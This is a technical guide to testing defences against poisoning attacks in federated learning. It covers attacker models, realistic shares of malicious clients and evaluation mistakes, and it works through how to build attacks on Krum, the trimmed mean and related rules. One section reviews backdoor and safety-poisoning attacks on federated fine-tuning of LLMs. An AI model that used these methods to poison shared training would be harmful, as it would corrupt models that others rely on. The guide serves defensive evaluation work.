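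This works less well against a defence that checks several measures. Suppose the task loss is 10 and two penalties have values of 1 and 0.0001. Training will reduce the large terms and almost ignore the smallest, even if that measure is the one that exposes the attacker. Krauß and Dmitrienko's "strong adaptive adversary" first multiplies every term up to the size of the largest:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots)$$

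In this example $\lambda_1=10$ and $\lambda_2=100{,}000$, so each penalty starts at 10. The attacker can also keep chosen parameters out of training, or replace them afterwards with values from an honestly trained model. This attacker circumvented all nine existing defences it was tested against. MESAS, a defence that checks six measures, was proposed in response. An attack with a single penalty is therefore a weak test of a defence that combines several checks.

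The word "adaptive" can also describe an attacker who reacts as training proceeds. Shejwalkar and colleagues use it for attackers who craft new poison in each round in which the server selects them, rather than preparing their data once before training. Such an attacker may follow the global model closely but ignore the defence, while an attacker who prepares data only once can still tailor it to the defence. Papers should state which of the defence's checks the attack's objective included, and what information the attacker used to revise the attack between rounds.

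### A ladder of attackers

The tests below are ordered by the attacker's knowledge and access, from attacks that take no account of the defence to an attacker who sees everything. The attacker's goal and the share of malicious clients stay the same throughout, so that a change in the result comes from knowledge or access.

| Attacker | Knowledge and powers | What one may claim if the defence holds |
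|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Runs a known attack unchanged | It resists that attack, on this task and at this share |
| Data-only | Changes training examples to suit the rule, but cannot see the model or write updates | It resists the tested poisoning by people who have not broken into the training software |
| Rule-blind | Writes updates and sees the global model and its own clients' data, but does not know the rule | It resists this attacker while the rule stays secret |
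| Rule-aware | Also knows the rule and its parameters, and estimates honest updates from its own clients | It resists the tested adaptive attacks by someone who has read the server's code |
| Fully informed | Also sees the current honest updates before sending its own | It resists the tested attacks without relying on the secrecy of honest updates |

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels and signs. These attacks belong on the first rung unless the tester tunes them to the defence. Stopping there can miss serious weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues tested FLAME, it held against a fixed attack but failed even against an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates.

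The lower the rung on which a defence fails, the worse the failure, because more people could carry out the attack. A defence that fails only on the top rung can still be useful. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) reports such a case for DnC, a rule that removes suspicious updates. With 20% malicious clients and handwriting data that differed between clients, DnC failed against attackers who knew the honest updates but withstood all the attacks when they did not. Someone deploying DnC could reasonably rely on that result if honest updates stay hidden from attackers.

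A defence that passes a high rung still needs testing on the lower ones. An attacker with more knowledge could copy a simpler attack, but the attack a tester builds for that attacker may do less damage than the simple one. Özfatura and colleagues found a setting in which label flipping did more damage than attacks that required full knowledge. So it makes sense to run every rung up to the one named in the claim and report the most damaging result. If the defence keeps a history of clients or changes its threshold during training, attackers from the third rung upwards should also be able to revise their updates between rounds.

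### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Most published tests assume far more malicious clients than a large service running on phones is likely to face. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that studies of untargeted attacks commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They estimate, from surveys and discussions with specialists, that an attacker in cross-device training could plausibly control at most 0.1% of clients if the attacker only changes their training data, and 0.01% if the attacker writes the updates they send.

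Their main argument is that controlling a large share of devices is expensive. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a botnet or compromise a popular app. The malicious code then has to escape detection and keep up with changes in the training software, which takes skilled engineers who could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10% of devices, but could probably also take over the server, and then robust aggregation would no longer help.

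They found that even plain averaging lost little accuracy at these low shares. With 0.01% of clients writing malicious updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, they report a loss of ten points in the introduction but about two in the results section. Norm clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean reduced the loss to at most one point on all three datasets. They concluded that norm clipping, which needs hardly more computation than averaging, is enough to protect production systems from untargeted poisoning.

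The result for clipping is stronger than the result for averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by how much the attack lowers the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training. Under plain averaging, their attacker can multiply an update by $10^{20}$, and they acknowledge that selecting one malicious client stops all further learning. A model that trains well for several hundred rounds before this happens still gets a good score. This measure suits an operator who notices the damage and restores an earlier version, but a good score does not mean that training survives the attack.

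The low score also depends on small rounds. The server in these experiments drew 25 to 50 clients at a time. With 50 clients and a malicious share of 0.01%, a malicious client appears about once in 200 rounds. Production systems may draw 5,000 clients, and at the same share at least one malicious client appears in about 39% of rounds. The CIFAR-10 simulation had only 1,000 clients in total, and 0.01% of them is a tenth of a client, so it cannot represent a fixed set of compromised phones at that share. A tester needs 10,000 simulated clients to include even one.

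Khan and colleagues repeated the argument on a larger scale with posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of its 342,477 users became a client, and the server drew 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds to train a language model. The researchers estimate that making 20% of clients malicious would take about 60,000 devices in a population of roughly 300,000, which they consider impractical. With 20% malicious clients, the attack substantially damaged plain averaging. The paper gives both 5% and 2%, in the same paragraph, as the share below which the attack did no damage. The lower figure is the safer reading, and it would still mean almost 7,000 malicious users.

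This experiment shows only that this particular attack needs a share of clients that would be expensive to obtain in a population of this size. It does not show that averaging is safe at such shares, because Khan and colleagues ran only one attack, an existing method whose versions target rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. Averaging does not exclude outlying updates, so an attacker could have sent a much longer one. At a malicious share of 2%, nearly two thirds of rounds with 50 clients contain at least one malicious client, which would have given such an attacker many chances. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent changes, so it was not running plain averaging alone.

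Chen and colleagues ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets, which covered images, text and tables. They simulated 100 clients, of which the server drew 10 per round, and varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 10%. The server averaged the updates without any defence. In the "ideal" setting, clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, while in the "practical" one all three varied.

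Several attacks succeeded on almost every task under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended much more on the task. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, a backdoor based on rare inputs remained effective, but model replacement, Neurotoxin and the distributed backdoor did much worse. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and the two text datasets. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker. On the shopping data, the distributed backdoor succeeded at one share of malicious clients and did worse at others. Chen and colleagues give the success rates only as curves, so it is hard to judge how much ideal conditions overstate the attacks' success.

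They also propose replacing the success rate of the final round with measures over the last tenth of training. If $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$ and $W$ is the set of rounds in that last tenth, their measures are

$$\text{BSA}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}a_t,\qquad \text{BSV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}(a_t-\text{BSA})^2}.$$

BSA is the average success rate and BSV, despite the "variance" in its name, is the standard deviation. Suppose a backdoor succeeds 90% of the time in half of these rounds and 10% in the others. Its BSA is 50% and its BSV 40%, while a report on the final round alone would give either 90% or 10%. To show how the backdoor affects ordinary inputs, Chen and colleagues also report the mean and spread of accuracy on them over the same rounds. On the shopping data, ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share at which the distributed backdoor succeeded, so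 an operator would probably have noticed. For untargeted attacks, they apply the same two calculations to the accuracy lost in each round.

These measures are useful whatever one thinks of the threat model. The comparison between ideal and practical conditions is harder to apply to defended systems, because the server had no defence. Differences between clients can disrupt an attack on plain averaging, but they also make malicious updates harder for a robust rule to distinguish from honest ones. Chen and colleagues define the two settings with different data, devices and connections, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of random selection from the effect of those differences. Their "practical" shares are 10 to 1,000 times higher than the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

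The share of clients an attacker can realistically control also depends on the size of the service. At $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion devices costs $2.5 million, before engineers' pay. In a fleet of 100,000 devices, $25,000 buys 1%. Fake clients may be cheaper, because they are just programs that register as participants. Xie, Fang and Gong, in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), criticise earlier attacks for needing honest clients' updates or data. In one experiment they assume one fake client for every five genuine ones, and they include an older attack that needs no information about the genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume there are no fake clients. They argue that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is sensible, but a test that relies on those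 checks should state them as a condition.

In cross-silo training, a single dishonest member makes up a large share of the participants, such as 10% of a consortium of ten hospitals or 25% of a group of four banks. Krum's guarantee covers one malicious member only if the group has at least five members, and Bulyan's only if it has at least seven. Shejwalkar and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could write malicious updates in this setting, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software and an attacker would have to stay inside the system for a long time. They instead tested false data supplied by the members' customers and found it ineffective even against averaging. Attacks may therefore be rare, but an attacker who compromised one member's systems would still control that member's full share of the training, so a consortium should test with at least one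 whole member malicious.

It is still sensible to assume that the attacker knows the rule, and to take the number of malicious clients from the deployment. Each additional malicious client requires more resources, but an attacker who learns the rule once, from a leak, an insider or published code, can use it on every device. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume this knowledge, and give their model-poisoning attacker both the rule and the clipping bound. Because estimates of the number of malicious clients are so uncertain, results at several shares are more useful than a result at one.

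### When the server sees only the sum

Testers also have to specify what information the server has. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading any single client's update. In one common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks like noise, but the random vectors cancel when the server adds the messages. In the earlier example with four honest values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 and a malicious −29, the server would get only their sum, −25. It could compute the average, but it could not compute the median or identify the client that sent the −29.

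This rules out the usual forms of Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME, all of which compare or weight individual updates. It also rules out defences that record each client's past updates. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* similarly points out that backdoor defences from centralised training are usually incompatible with the cryptography that federated systems use. Even norm clipping, the low-compute defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, requires the length of each update. Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would skip this step unless it had to prove cryptographically that it had complied.

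Client-side clipping does work against a data-only attacker, who has not changed the training software. Limiting the number of examples each client may use also works, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found it highly effective against poisoned data. The server can still add noise to the sum or test the new global model before releasing it. Clients can still use Ditto, which Khan and colleagues classify as a defence applied during local training. Each client trains its own model and limits how far that model can move from the possibly poisoned global model.

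Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four offer secure aggregation and two offer a robust rule such as Krum. IBM's platform offers both, although the standard form of Krum could not run on updates that the server cannot read. Chen and colleagues exclude attackers who lengthen their updates, partly because most of these platforms do not hide updates from the server. If a deployment uses secure aggregation, the test should include these attackers.

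An operator can balance privacy and robustness by running secure aggregation within small groups and applying a robust rule to the group sums. Smaller groups give each client less privacy, but in larger groups a single malicious update can spoil more honest updates.

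## Setting up the training task and the measurements

After choosing an attacker, a tester has to pick a dataset, divide it among simulated clients and decide what to measure. Any of these choices can make a weak defence look strong. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers for such choices and found six common mistakes. They then re-ran experiments on three defences to see how much the mistakes matter.

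The three are the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and expels clients whose updates stray too far from the prediction. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack, once the operator has removed the malicious clients. The server repeats the training, but it estimates most honest updates from stored records and only occasionally asks clients for real ones. Unless noted otherwise, 20% of clients were malicious and ran the Stat-Opt attack, which pushes every parameter against the direction in which the honest average is moving.

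### Easy datasets

About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset. Models learn it so easily that even a successful attack does little damage. With FedAvg and the trimmed mean, Stat-Opt barely reduced accuracy on MNIST. Khan and colleagues report a drop of under 1% in one passage and a drop from 98% to 96% in another. On CIFAR-10, the drop reached 50%. Testing only on MNIST would therefore make the trimmed mean look more robust than it is.

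The other two defences showed the same pattern. FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. Honest updates on the two easier datasets lie close together, so a malicious one stands out.

FedRecover raised an attacked MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below its original level. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered models remained 11 and 19 points below their original accuracy. The difference in training algorithms does not explain these larger gaps. The MNIST model used FedSGD and the two harder tasks used FedAvg, but FedRecover fully restored MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when Khan and colleagues switched those to FedAvg.

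### Dividing the data among clients

About half of the papers gave every client a random sample of the same data, which removes heterogeneity. Some datasets have a natural division, such as FEMNIST, which can be split by writer. For the rest, testers mostly use one of two methods to create differences between clients artificially.

The Fang split takes its name from the first author of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. With $C$ classes, the tester forms $C$ groups of clients. An example of class $i$ goes to group $i$ with probability $b$, called the bias, and to each other group with probability

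$$\frac{1-b}{C-1}.$$

The clients in a group then split its examples at random. With ten classes and $b=0.5$, half of the zeros go to one group and about 5.6% to each of the others. With $b=0.1$, every group gets the same mixture.

The Dirichlet split draws random shares instead. For each class, the tester draws shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the $K$ clients, which add up to 1, from a distribution with density

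$$f(p_1,\dots,p_K)\ \propto\ \prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\alpha-1}.$$

A small $\alpha$ gives most of a class to a few clients. With 100 clients, each client's share of a class averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 3 percentage points at $\alpha=0.1$. Clients differ more when $b$ is high or $\alpha$ is low.

Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Under the Fang split, every client had about 500 examples, and nearly all clients had all ten classes unless the bias was 0.9. Under the Dirichlet split, both the number of examples and the number of classes varied widely, as they do in real federated datasets. Each honest client also resembles many others under the Fang split, because clients in the same group hold nearly interchangeable data.

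They then trained on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Split | No attack | Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| Fang, $b=0.1$ (clients alike) | 89 | 84 |
| Fang, $b=0.9$ (clients very different) | 84 | 75 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ (clients different) | 88 | 80 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ (clients very different) | 86 | 59 |

Without an attack, the most uneven Dirichlet split gives slightly better accuracy than the most uneven Fang split. Under attack, its accuracy is 16 points lower than the Fang split's. Honest clients' values for each parameter are more spread out under the Dirichlet split, so the trimmed mean accepts more extreme malicious values. A tester who measures accuracy only without an attack can't detect this difference. Two papers could also reach opposite verdicts on the same defence while both describing their data as heterogeneous.

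A paper should therefore state the parameter and the number of clients as well as the name of the method. The "practical" setting of Chen and colleagues uses $\alpha=0.9$, which is milder than either Dirichlet setting in the table.

### Training algorithm and scale

About 40% of the papers trained with FedSGD, which needs many more rounds than FedAvg. In the original FedRecover experiments on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% with 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds of FedAvg, and the same attack lowered accuracy by only two points. They attribute the difference to the attacker having less time.

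Slow training makes an aggregation rule look weaker, so a new rule tested with FedAvg will seem better than an old one tested with FedSGD. But it makes repair methods look better by giving them more damage to repair. With FedAvg on the two easy datasets, there was so little damage that retraining from scratch, with the same number of real client updates, worked as well as FedRecover. In another comparison, FedRecover reached about 76%, while 40 rounds of ordinary retraining with honest clients reached about 80%. A repair method needs to be compared with retraining, since an operator can always retrain.

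Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device setting, where the attacker usually controls a much smaller share of clients. The StackOverflow experiment showed that results depend strongly on this share. Scale also rules out some defences, such as FLDetector and FedRecover, because they need a record of each client's earlier updates, which cross-device servers rarely have. Even in a simulation, storing every client's updates over 1,000 rounds of MNIST training took about 200 GB.

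### Weak attacks and overall accuracy

Forty percent of the papers rely on simple attacks, which Khan and colleagues consider one of the most consequential mistakes. Even switching between published attacks changes the result. On the most uneven Dirichlet split of Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 59% under Stat-Opt and 51% under Dyn-Opt, which recalculates the largest acceptable perturbation every round. Neither attack works against every defence, and breaking FLDetector required an attack built for it.

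A backdoor test with an unrealistic trigger, like a test with a weak attack, can miss a defence's weaknesses. Most image experiments use a small coloured patch in a corner. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) instead used natural features such as sunglasses and trained the malicious updates to stay close to honest ones. These backdoors had high success rates against the trimmed mean, MultiKrum, FLAME and a newer defence called FilterFL, and left ordinary accuracy intact. A defence that has passed only patch tests may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks like these.

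The sixth mistake is reporting only a single accuracy for the global model. Only 4% of the papers gave results for individual clients. On FEMNIST with the trimmed mean, the attack lowered global accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

Uneven classes cause a similar problem. If class $c$ has $n_c$ test examples and accuracy $a_c$, then

$$\text{overall accuracy}=\frac{\sum_c n_c a_c}{\sum_c n_c},\qquad \text{per-class mean}=\frac1C\sum_c a_c.$$

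Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which left the tenth with more than half of the training data. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% they measured with balanced classes, but the mean of the per-class accuracies was only 27%. Accuracy on the large class was 64%, so the other nine averaged about 23%. The imbalance would seem to have made the model more robust if overall accuracy were the only measure.

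### What to record

The basic result of a test is four accuracies: with and without the defence, each with and without the attack. Comparing accuracy with and without the defence shows how much the defence lowers it when nobody attacks and how much it raises it under attack. Under the mimic attack, for example, Krum did worse than plain averaging. A paper that reported only Krum's accuracy with and without the attack would not show this.

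Testers should keep these accuracies for every round to calculate the averages Chen and colleagues propose. These records also show whether an attack caused a brief dip or lasting damage. Testers should also record the finished model's accuracy for each class and each client, including both the mean and the results for the worst-off clients.

Two error rates matter for a defence that removes clients: the share of honest clients it removes (the false positive rate) and the share of malicious clients it keeps (the false negative rate). Khan and colleagues set both to 0.3 in a FedRecover experiment on FEMNIST with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious. At these rates the detector removes 72 honest clients and keeps 18 malicious ones. With ten initial rounds of real updates, FedRecover then reached 67% accuracy, hardly better than the attacked model's 66%.

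A defence can add training time, memory use, storage, communication and work for clients. It helps to list these separately, because a defence may add little to one and a lot to another. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest version of *Safe-FedLLM*, their defence for language models, lengthened training only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, but raised graphics memory use from about 21 GB to 41 GB.

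### Do these findings hold for language models?

Khan and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed tested image classifiers almost exclusively. People now also use federated training to fine-tune large language models, usually with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. For each chosen weight matrix, the client learns two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product, $\Delta W=AB$, is the change to that matrix.

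The server can then combine either the products or the $A$s and $B$s separately, and the results differ. If one client sends $A=1, B=3$ and another sends $A=3, B=1$, averaging the products gives 3, but averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gives 2 for each, and so a product of 4. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack on servers that combine the two parts separately. A robust rule applied to each part doesn't check the product, which is what changes the model, so testers should say whether they apply the rule to the products or to the separate parts.

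Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B with ten clients, three of which trained on unsafe conversations. They measured safety as the share of answers to harmful requests that passed a pattern-matching check. With one pair of datasets, the score was 91% when all clients were honest. Under attack, it was 52% with plain averaging and between 52% and 62% with seven robust rules, including MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. With another pair, plain averaging scored 49%, and five of the seven rules scored lower.

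These failures have two possible causes. The server drew only three clients per round, too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one malicious client. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three clients were malicious, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work then. The experiment shows that the rules fail in rounds with very few clients, but not how much of the failure is specific to language models.

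*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) avoids this problem. All ten clients took part in every round, and two were malicious, a number within Krum's limit. The attack taught Llama2-7B to refuse questions on a chosen topic. It was not stopped by MultiKrum or by FreqFed, which filters updates by their frequency components. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) looked at the weights that several rules gave to each client. The rules failed to identify the malicious clients, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

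Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, suggest a reason. They tested three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and found that malicious updates resembled one another more than honest updates did. The malicious clients shared a goal, while the honest ones had different data. A rule that favours updates that closely agree can then favour the attacker. When the backdoor was meant to make LLaMA2-7B-Chat respond negatively, five attacks succeeded 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging and 49% to 88% with FLAME. The exceptions were mostly on the Mistral model, where FLAME and FreqFed sometimes stopped an attack almost completely.

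A fourth experiment had a different outcome. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, gave ten clients similar question-and-answer data and put poisoned examples into some of their datasets. All clients followed the training procedure. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, but failed beyond that. The attacker was weaker than in the other experiments because no client crafted or scaled up its update, and the similar data made defence easier.

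The warning about similar clients therefore seems to hold for language models too, although no one has varied only the data and kept the attack fixed, as Khan and colleagues did with images. Good results for the trimmed mean or Krum on image classifiers are poor evidence that the same rules will protect a language model. The language-model experiments also repeat one of the six mistakes, because results from ten clients are weak evidence about a fleet of phones.

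A tester who measures only helpfulness can miss an attack on safety. In the experiment of Tao and colleagues, the attack cut the safety score from 91% to 52% but raised the score for ordinary helpfulness from 2.7 to 3.2 out of 10.

Backdoor tests should also include the same prompts without the trigger. In the jailbreak tests of Chen, Xu and colleagues, the undefended LLaMA model complied with 40% to 47% of harmful requests without the trigger and 43% to 57% with it, so training had mostly made the model generally unsafe and the trigger added little. In their abstract, they claim success rates below 10% for their defence, FedGraph, but when they tested how often the defended model misclassified film reviews, the rate with the trigger was still 29% to 50%. The rate without it was about as high, so FedGraph had largely removed the trigger's effect, but the model still made many errors.

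### Two worked set-ups

The table describes one test for a consortium of twenty institutions and one for a keyboard app. The training settings come from Khan and colleagues, who used the CIFAR-10 settings with 100 clients. With only twenty clients, the tester should retune the learning rate without an attack and then keep it fixed.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Task | CIFAR-10 images | Next-word prediction on StackOverflow posts |
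| Clients | 20, all in every round | 342,477, with 50 drawn at random per round |
| Division of data | Identical mixtures; Dirichlet with $\alpha=0.5$ and $0.1$ | By user |
| Model | ResNet-20, an image network | A small recurrent network with a 10,000-word vocabulary |
| Client training | 2 passes, batches of 16, learning rate 0.01 | 1 pass, batches of 16, learning rate 0.001 |
| Server | FedAvg, 100 rounds | Adam with learning rate 0.01, 1,500 rounds |
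| Malicious clients | 1, 2 and 4 | 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% (34, 342 and 3,425) |
| Attacks | Label flipping, Stat-Opt, Dyn-Opt and one built for the defence | Poisoned text, a lengthened update and one built for the defence |
| Also record | Accuracy per class and per institution; both detection error rates | Accuracy of the worst-served tenth of users; trigger success with and without the trigger |

In the cross-silo test, each division of the data is run once without an attack and twelve times with one (four attacks, each with three different numbers of malicious clients). Repeating these 13 runs with and without the defence gives 26 configurations. Three divisions make 78 configurations, and five random seeds bring the total to 390 training runs. Both the division of the data and the choice of malicious clients should be redrawn for every seed, because at $\alpha=0.1$ some institutions hold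 far more data than others, and a malicious one with a large dataset has more weight under plain averaging.

In the cross-device test, the server makes 75,000 client selections during training. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, only seven or eight of those selections should pick a malicious client. Results will depend heavily on when this happens, so this share needs more random seeds than the others. At least one malicious client appears in about 5% of rounds when the share is 0.1%, and in about 39% when it is 1%.

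Because the server uses Adam, the tester should also run plain averaging without Adam, to separate the optimiser's effect from the defence's. For backdoors, the tester should continue training for several hundred rounds after the last malicious update and record the success rate throughout.

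## Building an attack on a known aggregation rule

Both set-ups include an attack built for the defence under test. When the tester knows the aggregation rule, the attack comes from one calculation. The attacker writes down the condition an update must meet for the rule to accept it, chooses a direction that harms the model, and finds the largest step in that direction that still meets the condition. Each malicious client sends

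$$m = b + \gamma p,$$

where $b$ is a starting point, usually the average of the honest updates, $p$ is the harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the size of the step.

When a condition is too complicated to solve on paper, the attacker can run a private copy of the rule, double $\gamma$ until the rule rejects $m$, and then repeatedly halve the gap between the largest accepted step and the smallest rejected one. Ten halvings shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. This assumes that the rule accepts every step shorter than an accepted one, which the attacker can check with a few trial values.

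Other rules have no sharp boundary between accepting and rejecting an update. With the trimmed mean, for example, a malicious value can make the result worse even when the rule discards it. Against such a rule, the attacker looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the aggregate furthest in the harmful direction.

### A trimmed mean with seven clients

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two malicious clients want to lower the result. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values, then averages the remaining three.

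| Both malicious clients send | Values the server averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| −100 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Sending −100 does no more damage than sending 0.8. In the last row, the server discards the two malicious values as the two lowest, so it trims no honest values at the low end. It still drops 1.1 and 1.2 at the high end, so it averages the three lowest honest values. With $f$ attackers and $f$ values trimmed at each end, the worst possible result is always the average of the lowest $n-2f$ honest values. An attacker should prefer 0.8 because it coincides with an honest value, so an additional check on length or distance is unlikely to detect it.

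The result is 0.1 below the honest average. The five honest values have a standard deviation of 0.141, so the shift is 0.71 standard deviations, too small to notice in one parameter. Over a million parameters with the same standard deviation, the total shift is about 710 standard deviations, because it grows by the same $\sqrt d$ factor that left a gap in Bulyan. A typical honest update lies even further from the average, at about 1,000 standard deviations. But honest deviations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the server averages many clients, while the attacker chooses the direction of every shift, so the shifts need not cancel.

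*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) measured what shifts of this size do to a model. The paper's experiments moved every parameter of every client by a fixed number of standard deviations, with no defence on the server. A CIFAR-10 model with about a million parameters reached 59.6% accuracy without a shift, 28.4% with a shift of 0.5 and 20.9% with a shift of 1. On MNIST, with about 80,000 parameters, the same shifts lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%. A shift of 0.71 falls between these two, but the comparison is rough because the standard deviation behind it comes from only five clients.

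### ALIE and the number of attackers

The attack in *A Little Is Enough*, usually shortened to ALIE, starts from the honest average and uses the spread of the honest values as its direction. For parameter $j$, with honest mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, every malicious client sends

$$m_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j.$$

The attacker chooses $z$ so that the malicious value is likely to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie even further out. There are 26 honest clients, so the malicious value must be more extreme than no more than 24 of them. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function $\Phi$, the largest permitted deviation satisfies

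$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f} = \frac{24}{26},$$

which gives $z\approx1.43$. This is the formula that Zhang and colleagues use in *SoK*, and a reviewer's restatement in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) agrees with it. The preprint of *A Little Is Enough* divides by all 50 clients, although only honest ones can lie further out by chance, and gets 1.75. A test report should say which version it used.

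With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the right-hand side is 49/80 and $z$ falls to about 0.29. The attackers need the support of 31 honest clients, which they can get only by staying close to the centre. With 10 attackers $z$ is 0.11, and with five it is 0.04. With one attacker $z$ is slightly negative, so the formula allows no harmful shift.

At realistic shares of attackers, ALIE with its own formula is nearly harmless, so surviving it is weak evidence that a defence works. The attack is this weak because the formula is designed to control the median, and attackers can move the trimmed mean much further than the formula does. Suppose there are 80 honest clients with normally distributed values and 20 attackers, and the server trims 20 values at each end. With $z=0.29$ the result moves by about 0.10 standard deviations. With $z=1$ it moves by 0.31, even though the server now discards some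 of the malicious values. Malicious values beyond every honest one move it by 0.42, so a tester who stops at $z=0.29$ finds less than a quarter of the possible damage.

Baruch and colleagues used shifts well above this limit in their experiments. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula above gives a limit of 0.36, but they used 1.5 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they used a shift of 1 with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative falls, since accuracy started at 59.6%.

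Krum did worst because it selects a single update and uses it unchanged. An update shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter is about as far from the honest updates as they are from one another, and identical copies from the other attackers lower its score, which makes Krum more likely to select it. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of clients malicious. Bulyan suffers because its first step can increase the proportion of malicious updates. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, that step keeps 27 updates, which may include all 12 malicious ones. Plain averaging dilutes the attack, since a shift of 1.5 standard deviations from 24% of clients moves the average by only 0.36.

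This doesn't make averaging the safer rule, because one malicious client can easily defeat it by sending a very large update. Baruch and colleagues suggest assigning one client to do this in case the server only averages, while the others run ALIE. A fair comparison tests each rule against the best attack the tester can find for it.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the same limits. The attacker trains on the backdoor task with a penalty on each parameter's distance from the honest mean $\mu_j$, measured in units of $z\sigma_j$. The attacker then moves any parameter outside $\mu_j\pm z\sigma_j$ back to the boundary. Baruch and colleagues tested this with 12 malicious clients out of 51 and $z=0.2$, using a bright 5-by-5 square in the corner of an image as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 81% under the trimmed mean, 95% under Krum and 84% under Bulyan, but 7%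 under plain averaging. Ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% under the three robust rules.

A Little Is Enough (ALIE) requires only the mean and spread of honest updates, which the attacker can estimate from the malicious clients' own data. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule. The estimate relies on all clients having similar data, so it will be wrong if there are only a few malicious clients and their data is unusual.

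### Reversing the direction of training

The proofs for Krum and the median limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient $g$. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that a small training step lowers the loss only if the two point in broadly the same direction, which means that their inner product must be positive:

$$\langle g,\ \text{aggregate}\rangle > 0.$$

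Late in training, the gradient is small, but the differences between clients remain. An error within the proven limit can then be larger than the gradient and reverse its direction.

Their attack, inner-product manipulation, sends the honest average backwards:

$$m = -\varepsilon\, b.$$

This is the general formula with $p=-b$ and $\gamma=1+\varepsilon$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both ALIE and this attack as the honest mean plus a multiple of a direction, and uses $\varepsilon=0.1$. In *SoK*, $\varepsilon$ multiplies the sum of the honest gradients instead of their average, so with 80 honest clients the same $\varepsilon$ produces an update 80 times as long.

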